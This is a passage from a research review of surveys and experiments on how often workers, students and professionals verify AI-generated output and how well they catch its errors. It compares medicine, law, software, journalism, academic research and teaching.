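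*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, an article from The Conversation hosted on the University of Melbourne's website, reports that AI literacy and training are associated with more critical engagement and fewer errors. ("Workslop" is poor AI-made work that someone else has to fix.) The 2025 study supports the claim about engagement. It gives no separate error figures for trained employees, and they do worse on its combined measure, which includes mistakes.

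### Gender and industry

Gillespie and colleagues found no gender differences in AI use at work or in attitudes towards it. This fits the small gap in chatbot use between American men and women in Pew's survey, but it doesn't show that men and women check AI output equally.

With so many respondents, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the researchers reported only differences with an effect size of at least 0.03. The 13-point gap in critical engagement between trained and untrained employees just met that threshold. A gap of 5 or even 10 points between men and women would probably have gone unreported. The study rules out a large gender difference but not a modest one, which we would expect given the small differences in men's and women's attitudes.

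By the same threshold, the study found no differences in complacent or inappropriate use among the 18 industries it covered, after adjusting for frequency of use. But 72–85% of employees in information technology, media and finance used AI at work, compared with 43–47% in government, healthcare and transport. A bank would therefore probably let through more AI errors than a hospital of the same size, even if their staff were equally careful.

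Industry is also only a rough guide to occupation. Healthcare includes surgeons, receptionists and payroll staff, whose reasons to check AI output have little in common. The researchers didn't try to make the sample representative of each industry, and the number of employees sampled ranged from 527 in real estate to 3,415 in manufacturing. They say the comparisons show broad trends.

### What goes with critical engagement

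The researchers also built a statistical model to find out which characteristics go with critical engagement, using employees whose organisations use AI. The model estimates the link with each characteristic while holding the others constant. A coefficient of 0.41 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on that characteristic tend to score 0.41 standard deviations higher on critical engagement. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores are spread.)

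| Characteristic | Link with critical engagement |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | +0.41 |
| Trust in AI at work | −0.24 |
| Performance benefits from AI | +0.21 |
| Governance of AI by the employer | +0.11 |
| Negative effects of AI at work | +0.06 |

AI literacy has the strongest link to critical engagement, but people in this study rated their own literacy, and Verí found almost no correlation between such ratings and test scores. Some of the literacy questions also resemble the critical engagement questions. For example, one literacy question asks whether people can identify ethical issues with the use of AI, and one critical engagement question asks whether they think about such issues. Part of the 0.41 link may therefore exist only because people who think highly of their AI skills also think highly of their AI habits.

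Among people who rate their AI skills equally and get equal benefits from AI, those who trust it more tend to examine its output less. But people who trust AI more don't necessarily examine its output less overall. People with more training trust AI more, and if the same is true of people who rate their AI skills highly, the effect of their skills could cancel out or outweigh the effect of their trust. That might be why people in EY's survey reviewed AI output more in the countries that were most comfortable with AI, although EY measured comfort, not trust.

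Governance, such as monitoring AI systems and making someone accountable for them, had a weak positive link with critical engagement. An employer's AI strategy, culture and support for learning had no discernible independent link with it, which the researchers attribute to these factors' overlap with AI literacy.

In a companion model, self-rated literacy was also the strongest predictor of how often people use AI (0.46). People who rate themselves as more literate scrutinise AI more but also use it more. Whether they let more or fewer errors through depends on whether the extra scrutiny outweighs the extra use.

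These links don't show causation, because the study is cross-sectional, meaning that it questioned each person only once. The researchers also state that readers should not infer causes from it. Knowing about AI may lead people to check its output, but people who check also learn how AI fails. Or conscientious employees may both sign up for courses and check their work. Telling these explanations apart would require something like a trial that assigns training at random.

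The study also found that employees under more strain at work reported more complacent use, with a correlation of 0.31. Strain therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in complacent use, more than twice the figure for age, though the correlation apparently isn't adjusted for how often people use AI. Strained employees may have no time to check the output, or people with a lot to do may use AI more.

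### Managers and executives

Managers in the Melbourne study used and trusted AI more than other employees did. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, describes a newer American survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, run by Charter, a media and research company that covers the workplace. A third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reported the same two-to-one ratio in October, apparently from the same survey.

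Trusting AI over one's own judgment is close to the definition of automation bias, but the survey asked about trust, not checking. An executive might trust a chatbot's market forecast over her own and still have an analyst check the numbers. If she doesn't, any error in the forecast may spread further than a junior employee's would, because fewer people can send her work back.

Batchelder also reports that Gen Z is more skeptical, whereas the Melbourne study found that employees under 35 trusted AI at work more than older ones did. The age groups differ, since the oldest members of Gen Z are 29 and many of the under-35s in 2024 were millennials. The surveys are also almost two years apart and cover different countries. Few people in their twenties are executives, so rank may explain some of the difference between generations in the Charter survey.

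SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey by an American association of human resources professionals, found that 45% of entry-level and early-career workers felt pressure to use AI in their jobs, the highest share of any career stage. Among all workers who use AI, 44% described their own output as "AI slop", which suggests that people don't always fix the problems they notice.

### Other workforce surveys

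Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* is the most quoted recent American survey on whether workers review AI output. The company, which sells résumé-writing software, surveyed 1,012 employed adults in December 2025. It announced the results in April 2026, according to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026).

Among workers, 40% say they review AI output every time before using it, 25% review it most of the time, 17% review it only when something seems off, and 18% usually trust it as it is. The headline figure, that 35% rarely or only occasionally review output, combines the last two groups. However, workers who review output only when something seems off may read everything they get and look up the parts that seem wrong, which isn't quite the same as rarely reviewing.

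It is also unclear who answered the question about reviewing. Only 40% of respondents said they had ever used AI tools for work, yet the answers add up to 100%. Either only users answered, which means the results come from about 400 people, or everyone did, and more than half were describing something they had never done. In another question, 52% said AI plays some role in their working week, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% figure unless some were thinking of AI that their colleagues or employers use.

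Taken at face value, the 65% who review output most or all of the time is not far from the 56% in the Melbourne study who verify it that often. But "review" is a looser word than "verify" and could mean reading an email over before sending it. Resume Now lists the sex and generation of its sample but doesn't break down reviewing habits by either.

Other surveys give a more reassuring picture, largely because they ask about something else:

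- A British survey of 1,000 business decision-makers, described by Onrec, a recruitment news site, found that 99% spend at least some time each week checking AI output. Someone who glances over one email a week would count.
- In a survey for Connext, an outsourcing company, only 17% of 1,000 Americans who use AI at work thought it could run with minimal human involvement, according to HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*. Thinking that AI needs oversight is an opinion, and many people presumably hold it without doing the overseeing.
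- SurveyMonkey (2026) found that only 6% of AI users go to AI first when they face a task, while 58% try to work it out themselves first, and concluded that workers show no signs of overreliance. Having an answer of one's own to compare does help in spotting errors, but the question was about the order in which people do things, not about what they do with the AI's answer.

Resume Now announced that a third of workers barely review AI output. Four months later it ran another survey, which CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI* covered under a headline about the 97% of workers who put human judgment first. Both results can be true, since workers may believe human judgment should come first and still not check what AI produces.

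In both the Melbourne study and the Resume Now survey, more than half of workers said they check AI output at least most of the time. This conflicts with the headline of a TechRadar article, *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026), which says that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. Workers may well be exaggerating how often they check, but nearly all of those who said they check would have to be exaggerating for the headline to be right.

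### Students

The Melbourne study also included 2,499 students, most of them at university. Of those who use AI in their studies, 76% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, compared with 66% of employees. These figures include people who had done so only rarely; 49% of students and 42% of employees had done so more often. About two thirds of the students said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 81% said they had put in less effort because they knew they could rely on it.

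Students also use AI more than employees do. In the study, 83% of students used it regularly for their studies, while 58% of employees used it regularly at work. The comparison of lapses doesn't adjust for this difference. EdCentral's *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (2026) describes a later British survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 95% of students used AI in some form and 94% used generative AI to support assessed work.

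Students seem to be more careful than other respondents in a newer survey. The online document library Scribd (2026) surveyed 1,500 Americans who had recently read or downloaded a document online, plus 200 students and 200 educators. Among the students, 79% said they validate information always or frequently, compared with 67% of the whole sample. Just 22% of students trusted AI, about half the share in the general sample, and they ran into inaccuracies three times as often. They may have found more inaccuracies because AI makes more mistakes on academic questions, or because they checked more.

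Scribd has a commercial interest in this result because it sells access to documents written by people, and its press release presents human expertise as the remedy for unreliable AI. It also sponsored Education Week's *The Real Lesson From Students* (2026), an article that promotes the survey to teachers. The respondents were people who look things up in documents, and they probably check more than most. Even a random sample of 200 students would have a margin of error of about six points. The question was about validating information, which could include a web page or a textbook as well as a chatbot's answer.

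The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A student who checks frequently but has occasionally relied on an unchecked answer would count towards both Scribd's 79% and the Melbourne study's 76%. In the Melbourne study, 52% of students and 48% of employees regularly engaged critically with AI. Students there therefore reported more lapses than employees but also slightly more care, as trained employees did compared with untrained ones. Similarly, in Scribd's wider sample, 67% validated information always or frequently, yet 59% had used unverified AI information to support a professional decision in the past month.

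## What is known about single professions

Researchers who survey a single profession can ask about the checks its members make, such as whether a doctor compared a draft letter with the patient's record or a programmer ran the tests. But many of these surveys are small, covering one hospital or a few hundred volunteers, and companies that sell checking tools paid for some of the larger ones.

### Medicine

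Doctors use chatbots to look things up and to draft documents. A doctor who asks for a drug's maximum dose can check the answer against a guideline in about a minute, but one who asks for a discharge letter has to compare the draft with the patient's record, which may run to dozens of pages. Reading the letter alone isn't enough, because the AI may have left something out. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase et al., 2026) cites a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries, in which the AI's versions were rated as highly overall as the doctors' but contained more errors, mostly omissions. The clinician who puts AI-written text in the record is responsible for it.

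Some doctors check AI output mainly against what they already know. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, primary care doctors said they reread the output, asked the model further questions and went by gut feeling, though some also opened the references it gave. German trainees in general practice most often compared answers with guidelines and other clinical resources, according to *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. They also said that spotting a mistake depended on their own expertise, and one explained, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." By that account, checking is hardest for trainees on topics they haven't learned yet.

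The most useful figures on practising clinicians come from a survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues at a large teaching hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. They invited 315 doctors, nurses and public health specialists and analysed 126 responses. Of these respondents, 56 used generative AI at least once a week to draft, edit, summarise or translate clinical documents. These users reported verifying an average of 70% of AI outputs line by line before adding them to the record.

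Unlike most surveys, this one measures the share of answers checked, although respondents estimated the percentages themselves. The average also gives every user equal weight, so if the heaviest users check less than the others, the hospital's staff check fewer than 70% of the AI-drafted documents.

Of the 56 users, 36 reported noticing at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had entered the record, but users may have missed other errors.

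Users who trusted the accuracy of AI more verified a smaller share of its output (correlation −0.31). Regular users were about as likely as everyone else to worry about factual errors (73% versus 77%), but less likely to fear legal liability. Fear of liability may therefore do more to keep cautious clinicians from using AI than to make users check its output. Clinicians may also lose this fear after using AI for a while without trouble.

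#### Medical trainees

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* (Park, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) at one college and health system in Illinois from February to May 2025. Respondents rated how often they took each of four steps, from "never" to "always". Of the respondents, 67% said they cross-reference AI output with textbooks or other validated sources most of the time or always, and 77% said they verify the sources the AI gives that often.

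Only 49 of the 347 eligible trainees (14%) volunteered, in response to a flyer or group email. Trainees interested in using AI responsibly were probably more likely to reply.

The paper also reports that 60% of residents evaluate AI output for bias most of the time or always, compared with 45% of students. Only 13 residents took part, and no whole number out of 13 comes to 60%, so the figure must describe five or ten residents, presumably those who use AI and answered the question. If it was ten, six reported checking this often, and with two fewer the residents' figure would have been 40%, below the students'. The sample is too small to show that residents are more careful.

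Half of first- and second-year students verify their input data most of the time or always, compared with 72% of later-year students and residents. Input data is what the user gives the AI, such as a patient's test results. Verifying it prevents some wrong answers but doesn't show whether a given answer is right. Park and colleagues suggest that later-year trainees take more care because they use AI in more critical situations, which is plausible, since they treat patients.

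### Law

A lawyer who gets a case from a chatbot has to check whether it exists, whether it says what the chatbot claims, and whether a later court has overruled it. Looking the case up in a legal database takes a minute or so and shows whether it exists. Reading the judgment to see whether it supports the argument can take an hour. A lawyer who stops at the database search will not notice that the chatbot has misdescribed a real case.

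A lawyer who signs a court filing is personally responsible for it. In American federal courts, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims. A judge can fine a lawyer who has not made that inquiry, and blaming software for fabricated material is a poor defence.

Lawyers also write contracts and letters of advice, which no opponent checks for invented cases. An error in a contract may be discovered only when the parties have a dispute years later. Two lawyers in the same firm can therefore be equally responsible for their work but face very different odds that someone will find a mistake in it.

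Firm size could make checking more or less likely. A large firm can pay a second person to check every citation, while a lawyer who practises alone has nobody to hand the draft to. But several people may handle a draft in a large firm, and each may assume that someone else has checked it. Damien Charlotin's database of court cases can't show which effect is stronger, since it records only failures.

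### Software

Programmers have tools that do part of their checking. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. A test runs a piece of code on an input for which the programmer already knows the right output. Once someone has written a test, programmers can rerun it in seconds on every later version of the code.

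These tools catch only the faults they check for. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI for code that adds up an order, and the code wrongly applies a 10% discount to the delivery charge as well as the goods. The code compiles, runs and passes a test on an order without a discount. To find the mistake, someone has to know the shop's rule and either read that line closely or think to test a discounted order with a delivery charge.

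*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, who mostly relied on quick checks of AI code. Most (73%) ran the code and checked its output, but only 27% used unit tests (tests of one small piece of code) and 21% had a colleague review it. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running the code. Almost all (99%) had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

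#### Two figures of 48%

According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), only 48% of developers always check AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's record of changes). Sonar, which sells a tool for checking code, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025, and 48% completely agreed with a statement that they always check. Another 27% agreed somewhat, and 14% disagreed. A developer who checks nineteen times out of twenty might well answer "somewhat agree", so the other 52% include many people who usually check.

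Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked developers about their trust in AI output in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Of the 14,304 people who answered, 48% said they trust it when they can easily verify it, which was the most common answer. Only 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. The question measured trust, so the results don't show whether developers check the output.

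Stack Overflow reports that the share of respondents with some trust in AI output rose from 31% to 87% in a year. The 87% includes respondents who trust AI only if they can verify its output, or only for low-risk tasks. Those conditional answers probably explain much of the rise.

Developers seem to use AI where they can judge the results. Stack Overflow's survey summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

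#### Agents and the volume of code

AI agents carry out long programming tasks with little supervision. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write. Many had moved to coarser checks: 63% compared the output with the requirements, and 56% inspected the lines that had changed. Half required an additional human review for high-risk changes, which is a sensible way to ration attention if people can tell which changes are risky.

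*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the research and stands to gain if human review looks overstretched.

In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it joins the main project, but this review can be shallow. 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Some 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review their own code. An agent that misunderstood a requirement when it wrote the code may well misunderstand it again when it reviews it.

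Accountability is less clear in software development than in medicine or law. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system adds it to the product. Forty-eight percent of respondents named the person who requested the change, 14% named the person who approved it, and more than a third gave another answer. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach users, so in many companies nobody may be able to trace a bug back to a skipped check.

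#### Experience and company size

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) compared professional developers, novices and people with no programming training, with 54 in each group. All of them did "vibe coding", describing the software they wanted in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often", and only the untrained group included people who said they never check.

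The groups hardly differed in how good they thought the AI's code was, and all of them tended to agree that it can look correct but behave wrongly. Untrained people were more likely than professionals to ask the AI for another attempt instead of looking for the fault, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

Fawzy and colleagues then adjusted for how much people vibe code, how long they have done it and how many hours a week they program without AI. The professionals' odds of reporting more frequent checking were still 1.4 times those of the untrained group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.34, so the data are compatible with either no remaining difference or a large one. More hours of programming without AI did predict more checking. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect practice in writing and reading code rather than the job itself.

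Sonar doesn't publish the share of developers at each experience level who always check AI code, but it does publish how they rate the effort of reviewing it. Of developers with up to ten years' experience, 40% said AI code takes more effort to review than code a person wrote, compared with 29% of those with 20 years or more. The more experienced developers may find faults faster, or they may look less carefully. Sonar suggests that they either use AI in more targeted ways or believe they can catch problems, though that belief isn't evidence that they do.

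In Sonar's survey, 60% of developers at companies with more than 1,000 employees used static analysis on AI-generated code, compared with 51% at companies with fewer than 200. Static analysis software, which Sonar sells, scans code for known kinds of fault without running it. Developers at small companies were more likely to name correcting or rewriting AI code as one of their main sources of tedious work (28%, compared with 17% at large companies). This might be because small companies do fewer checks earlier on, or because they give more of their work to AI.

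### Journalism

Long before chatbots, journalists had rules for checking quotations against recordings and claims against the document or person they came from. A reporter who applies these rules to an AI summary of a 200-page report has to go back to the report, which can take as much time as the AI saved. If she misses an error, it appears under her name in an article her editor approved, and a false statement about a named person can bring a libel claim against the publisher.

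*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 parliamentary election, cites an analysis of AI guidelines in 17 countries, almost all of which require people to supervise the technology. It also cites several studies in which journalists took on the new tasks of monitoring AI and controlling its quality, and others that raise the concern that using AI under time pressure may lead to more errors. Frequent changes to the guidelines have left some journalists unsure what they are allowed to do.

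*On Controlled Change* (2025), an interview study in the Netherlands, found that one of the journalists' main concerns was that AI could erode verification and fact-checking. Journalists who worry about this may check more themselves, or they may be describing checks they see colleagues skip. Guidelines and worries are also poor predictors of what journalists do on deadline.

### Academic research

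Researchers who use AI to write code often can't recognise a wrong result, because nobody knows the right one yet. For example, the code might merge two files of patient data and, without warning, drop everyone who appears in only one of them. It would run and the graph would look reasonable, but the average would be wrong.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, by O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, analyses 506 accounts given by scientists in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them at American universities. Each scientist described one recent task and how they decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. To check it, 53% said they ran the code, 23% inspected the output, 19% read the code and 16% looked at a graph. Only 3% mentioned tests and 2% asked a colleague.

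The scientists wrote freely about one episode, while respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* described a general habit. The 27% of those respondents who used unit tests is therefore not evidence that scientists test AI code far less. Of the same scientists, 29% said they regularly use unit tests in their programming. Some may have left their tests out of the account, or thought a small script wasn't worth one.

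The checks varied little with years of programming experience, but confidence varied a good deal. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI to do the task more than they trusted themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more. How confident people were in their evaluation had no reliable link to the checks they described, so a scientist who feels sure her code is right may have checked it no more than one who has doubts. Over 40% of the accounts came from women, but the researchers compared checks only by experience and research area, not by gender.

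#### References, by career stage

Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *The Verification Gap*, asked 373 people in Pakistani medicine how they treat AI output, including references, before using it in academic or research work. They recruited respondents through WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn in May 2026. References are much easier to check than analyses, since a search of a journal database quickly shows whether a paper exists.

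Fifty-nine percent of respondents chose the answer that they use AI mainly to save time and effort and usually don't verify its output. Another 32% verified only selected outputs, 7% trusted most output that looked scientifically convincing, and 1% verified nearly everything.

| Role | Usually don't verify | Had never heard that AI can invent scientific information |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 74% | 41% |
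| House officers (newly qualified doctors) | 65% | 52% |
| Residents | 46% | 28% |
| Physicians | 56% | 51% |
| Faculty | 57% | 33% |

The gap between students and residents is too large to be due to chance in a sample this size, but the way the researchers recruited participants might have produced it. Physicians and faculty verified less than residents, so verification doesn't rise steadily with seniority. Students were less likely to verify than physicians even though more of them had heard that AI can invent information, so awareness doesn't explain the pattern either. Training in research methods, daily use of AI and number of publications were not significantly linked to verifying.

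Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Forty percent had never heard that AI can invent scientific information, yet 94% said they had personally found AI-generated information that proved incorrect or fabricated after verification. Some respondents may have counted small errors as "incorrect", and others may have answered without much thought. The answer that 59% chose also combines why people use AI with whether they verify its output, so no option exactly fit someone who uses AI to save time but does verify.

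The researchers also asked what respondents would do if one reference in an AI-written text turned out to be fake. 54% would remove that reference and keep using the rest, and 27% would verify everything else first. The second group has the better reasoning, because the AI that invented one reference also wrote the others.

A paper's authors are responsible for its contents, and a serious error can lead to a retraction. But peer reviewers often don't rerun the code or open every reference, so a mistake can remain in a published paper for years.

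### Teaching

A teacher can check an answer key for primary-school arithmetic almost at a glance. A handout on the causes of the First World War takes longer, because she has to look up whatever she doesn't know. Feedback on student essays takes the most work to check, because to judge whether the AI's comments on thirty essays are fair, she has to read all thirty, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

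Teachers answer to their school and to parents, and a wrong fact in a handout seldom leads to legal trouble. Pupils also have trouble noticing errors because they are still learning the subject. A good pupil who loses a mark may complain and expose a wrong answer key, but pupils may just memorise a wrong date. Much like the German trainees, a teacher who covers a subject outside her training needs the AI most where she is least able to correct it.

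### Comparing the professions

The professions differ in how much effort checking takes, how liable a person is for mistakes, and how soon mistakes are discovered. The entries below are rough judgements about typical work in each profession.

| Profession | Cost of a check | Personal liability | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Low for a dose, high for a letter based on a long record | High | Hours to months, sometimes never |
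| Law | Low for whether a case exists, higher for what it means | High, especially for court filings | Weeks in court, years for contracts |
| Software | Very low for code that won't run, high for subtle faults | Usually low, as the employer bears most of the cost | Seconds for a crash, months for a subtle fault |
| Journalism | Low for a quotation, high for a summary | Moderate, shared with editor and publisher | Often hours after publication |
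| Academic research | Low for a reference, high for an analysis | Moderate, mostly to reputation | Months to years, sometimes never |
| Teaching | Low for simple facts, high for marking | Low | Days, or never |

If people check more when checking is easy, mistakes have serious consequences for them and errors surface quickly, lawyers who write court filings are likely to be among the most careful users of AI, and teachers who use it for marking among the least careful. The evidence for each of these effects is uneven.

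Of the possible explanations for why people check AI output, the effort required has the best support. Half of the developers in the Stack Overflow survey say their trust depends on whether the output is easy to verify, and both developers and scientists run code far more often than they test it or ask a colleague. The evidence that liability leads people to check is weaker, since fear of liability in the Romanian hospital was associated with not using AI regularly. Feedback doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make people check. In the Pakistani survey, 86% said that finding a false answer had changed how they use AI, yet most of the sample still usually didn't verify.

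Separate surveys can't show whether doctors or programmers check more, or rank other occupations, because their questions are not comparable enough and the results vary widely even within one profession. In software, 25% read every line, 48% completely agree that they always check, and 82% say developers manually review most or all AI code. Among medical trainees, 77% of the Illinois sample verify the AI's references most of the time or always, while 74% of the Pakistani students usually don't verify its output.

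To compare occupations, researchers would have to ask people in each one the same question. The Romanian question would be a good start, because lawyers, reporters and teachers could also estimate what percentage of AI outputs they verified line by line before using them.

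## Experiments on who checks and who catches errors

Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong can show whether people's checks work, which surveys can't do. But most of these experiments compare versions of a chatbot, and few compare groups of people.

### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot to help answer them. The chatbot gave each participant about three right answers and three wrong ones, and nobody told them which were which. For example, one question asked which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot gave some participants the right answer, Colombia, and told others it was Venezuela.

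The chatbot's answer appeared on the page automatically, and a button below it opened a Google search. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot. They had installed a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memories.

Eighty-two participants opened at least one page other than an AI tool, such as search results, for each of the six questions. Another 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. Participants were no more likely to open such a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

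This pattern doesn't match how the participants described themselves. Based on their later explanations of how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, the researchers classed 115 of them as selective checkers, who look things up when, for example, an answer sounds wrong. But only 54 participants varied their use of ordinary web pages, so at least 61 of the selective checkers opened such pages either every time or never. Some may have been selective in other ways, such as consulting a second chatbot only when in doubt. Still, people who tell a survey that they check when something seems off may be describing a rule they don't follow.

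#### Which characteristics mattered

The researchers asked participants for their age, gender, education and frequency of chatbot use, but included none of these in their statistical models. They left out age and education partly because both overlapped with other measures. For example, older participants rated their own knowledge of chatbots somewhat lower (a correlation of −0.20). The researchers didn't compare checking by group, although they had the data to do so. The participants were 19 to 78 years old, about half were women, and two thirds had a degree.

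The models included trust in chatbots, "chatbot literacy" (self-rated familiarity with seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "token") and two ratings people gave for each question. The table shows how the odds change when a characteristic is one standard deviation higher. A figure of 1 means no change.

| Characteristic | Odds of opening a non-AI page | Odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong |
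|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Self-rated chatbot literacy | 1.8 (not significant) | 1.5 |
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 0.75 (not significant) | 0.64 |

Trust had by far the largest effect on checking, though the odds ratio of 0.07 makes the effect look larger than it is. For someone with a 50% chance of opening a page, trusting chatbots one standard deviation more would lower that chance to about 6%. But most participants opened pages always or never, and a little more trust would not have changed what they did. Averaged over all participants, the same rise in trust would lower a 50% chance to about 30%, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. By a similar calculation, trust explains about a fifth of the differences between people in how readily they check. Age, gender, education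 or occupation could account for some of the rest.

Yazan and colleagues describe trust as something people brought with them, but they measured it after the task. Participants who looked things up had just discovered that the chatbot was often wrong. This may have lowered their trust, which could explain some of the link between low trust and checking. Measuring trust before the first question would have avoided this problem.

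People who felt more familiar with a topic were less likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong. Hardly anyone claimed to know much about these topics (the average was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7), so this finding is about people with a vague sense of a subject, not experts. Someone who has heard of a famous experiment in which elephants recognised themselves in a mirror may be happy to accept that elephants were the first non-primates to do so. (Dolphins were.)

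#### Whether checking helped

The number of ordinary web pages people opened had no detectable relationship with whether they answered correctly, even when the chatbot was wrong. This doesn't show that searching the web is useless, because the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in the search results, which a quick search could easily seem to confirm. On plant biodiversity, for example, a Wikipedia article ranked Venezuela above Colombia. The experiment is a fair test of errors that chatbots pick up from the web, but a poor one of errors they invent, such as a nonexistent court case, because a search would probably find nothing to support them.

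People who more often consulted other AI tools answered more questions correctly, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where she opened more AI pages than usual. The people who consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of question, so these results give little support to the researchers' suggestion to check one AI with another.

In everyday life, probably far fewer than 82 people in 199 look up every answer. These participants knew the extension was recording them, had a search button, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may be unusual in other ways.

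### Fewer checks, better aimed

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied whether people check differently when they can see how uncertain a chatbot's answer is. The researchers had 192 Americans answer eight difficult medical questions. Each question came with an AI answer the researchers had prepared in advance, and four of these answers were wrong. The researchers logged whether participants clicked on the links in the answer or searched the web, and also recorded whether they ended up agreeing with the AI.

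A quarter of the participants saw only the answer. The others also saw one of three displays: an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram of the AI's argument with a score for each step, or red highlighting on the answer's less certain words.

People who saw the diagram checked much less. They clicked on a link for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. But they agreed with the AI just as often (67% in both groups) and answered correctly about as often (65% and 66%).

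One reason may be that they used their searches better. With the diagram, people ran searches to check 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. People with no display were about equally likely to check right and wrong answers, as were the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. In both experiments, at least half of the checks by people without help were of answers that were already correct.

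People who saw the highlighted words checked about as much as those with no display but agreed with the AI more often (73%). The diagram had changed checking but not agreement, so a study that recorded only one of these measures would have missed the effect of one of the displays.

Even without any display, participants accepted about half of the wrong answers, about as many as if they had guessed, since each question had only two possible answers. One participant who reported checking carefully through web searches and feeling very confident got half the questions right.

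Villavicencio and colleagues compared displays rather than groups of people. They also admitted only participants who had a degree, had used a chatbot before and worked outside medicine, which removed some of the differences that might matter.

#### Chatbots that an organisation stands behind

These experiments used general-purpose chatbots. Many people also get answers from a chatbot on the website of their bank, airline or hospital, and they might check those answers less because they assume the organisation has already checked them. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the research on such advisors and found that nobody has yet established whether people check their answers less than the results of an ordinary web search.

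Their review also gives a reason to doubt that general warnings help. In one experiment, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" while working on a diagnosis followed its advice about as readily as students who saw no warning. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail did improve people's ability to find its errors in three kinds of task. These results fit what Kelley and colleagues heard from the public, who disliked general warnings and wanted to know how to check the output.

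### How well people spot errors by reading

Many people never look up a chatbot's answer, so they catch only the errors they notice while reading. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this, showing 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of a chatbot conversation. Each person saw one answer, either right or wrong, for at least 30 seconds and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

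The answers covered three topics:

- How to care for a snake plant. The wrong answer recommended daily watering and direct sunlight, when the plant needs little water and indirect light.
- How fast a 2 kg block accelerates when pushed with a force of 4 newtons. The wrong answer multiplied the numbers instead of dividing them, and gave 8 instead of 2.
- The usual dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

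People rated the right answers 3.78 on average and the wrong answers 3.63. With so large a sample, this difference is statistically significant, but it is tiny. If we picked at random one person who saw a right answer and one who saw a wrong answer, the first would have given the higher rating about 55% of the time (counting half of the ties), compared with 50% if people couldn't tell the difference at all.

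Some of the screenshots included a label indicating that the chatbot was very confident or not very confident, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated answers with the high-confidence label 3.77 and those with the low-confidence label 3.62, a difference of 0.15, which is almost exactly the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers.

People were somewhat warier of the medical answers, but they gave lower ratings to correct and incorrect ones alike, so their wariness didn't make them better at recognising the wrong dose. Such caution prevents a mistake only if it leads someone to look up the dose.

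When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct, trust in the chatbot fell sharply among people who had seen a wrong one. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers became more than twenty times as large. So people cared whether the chatbot was right, but most hadn't been able to tell.

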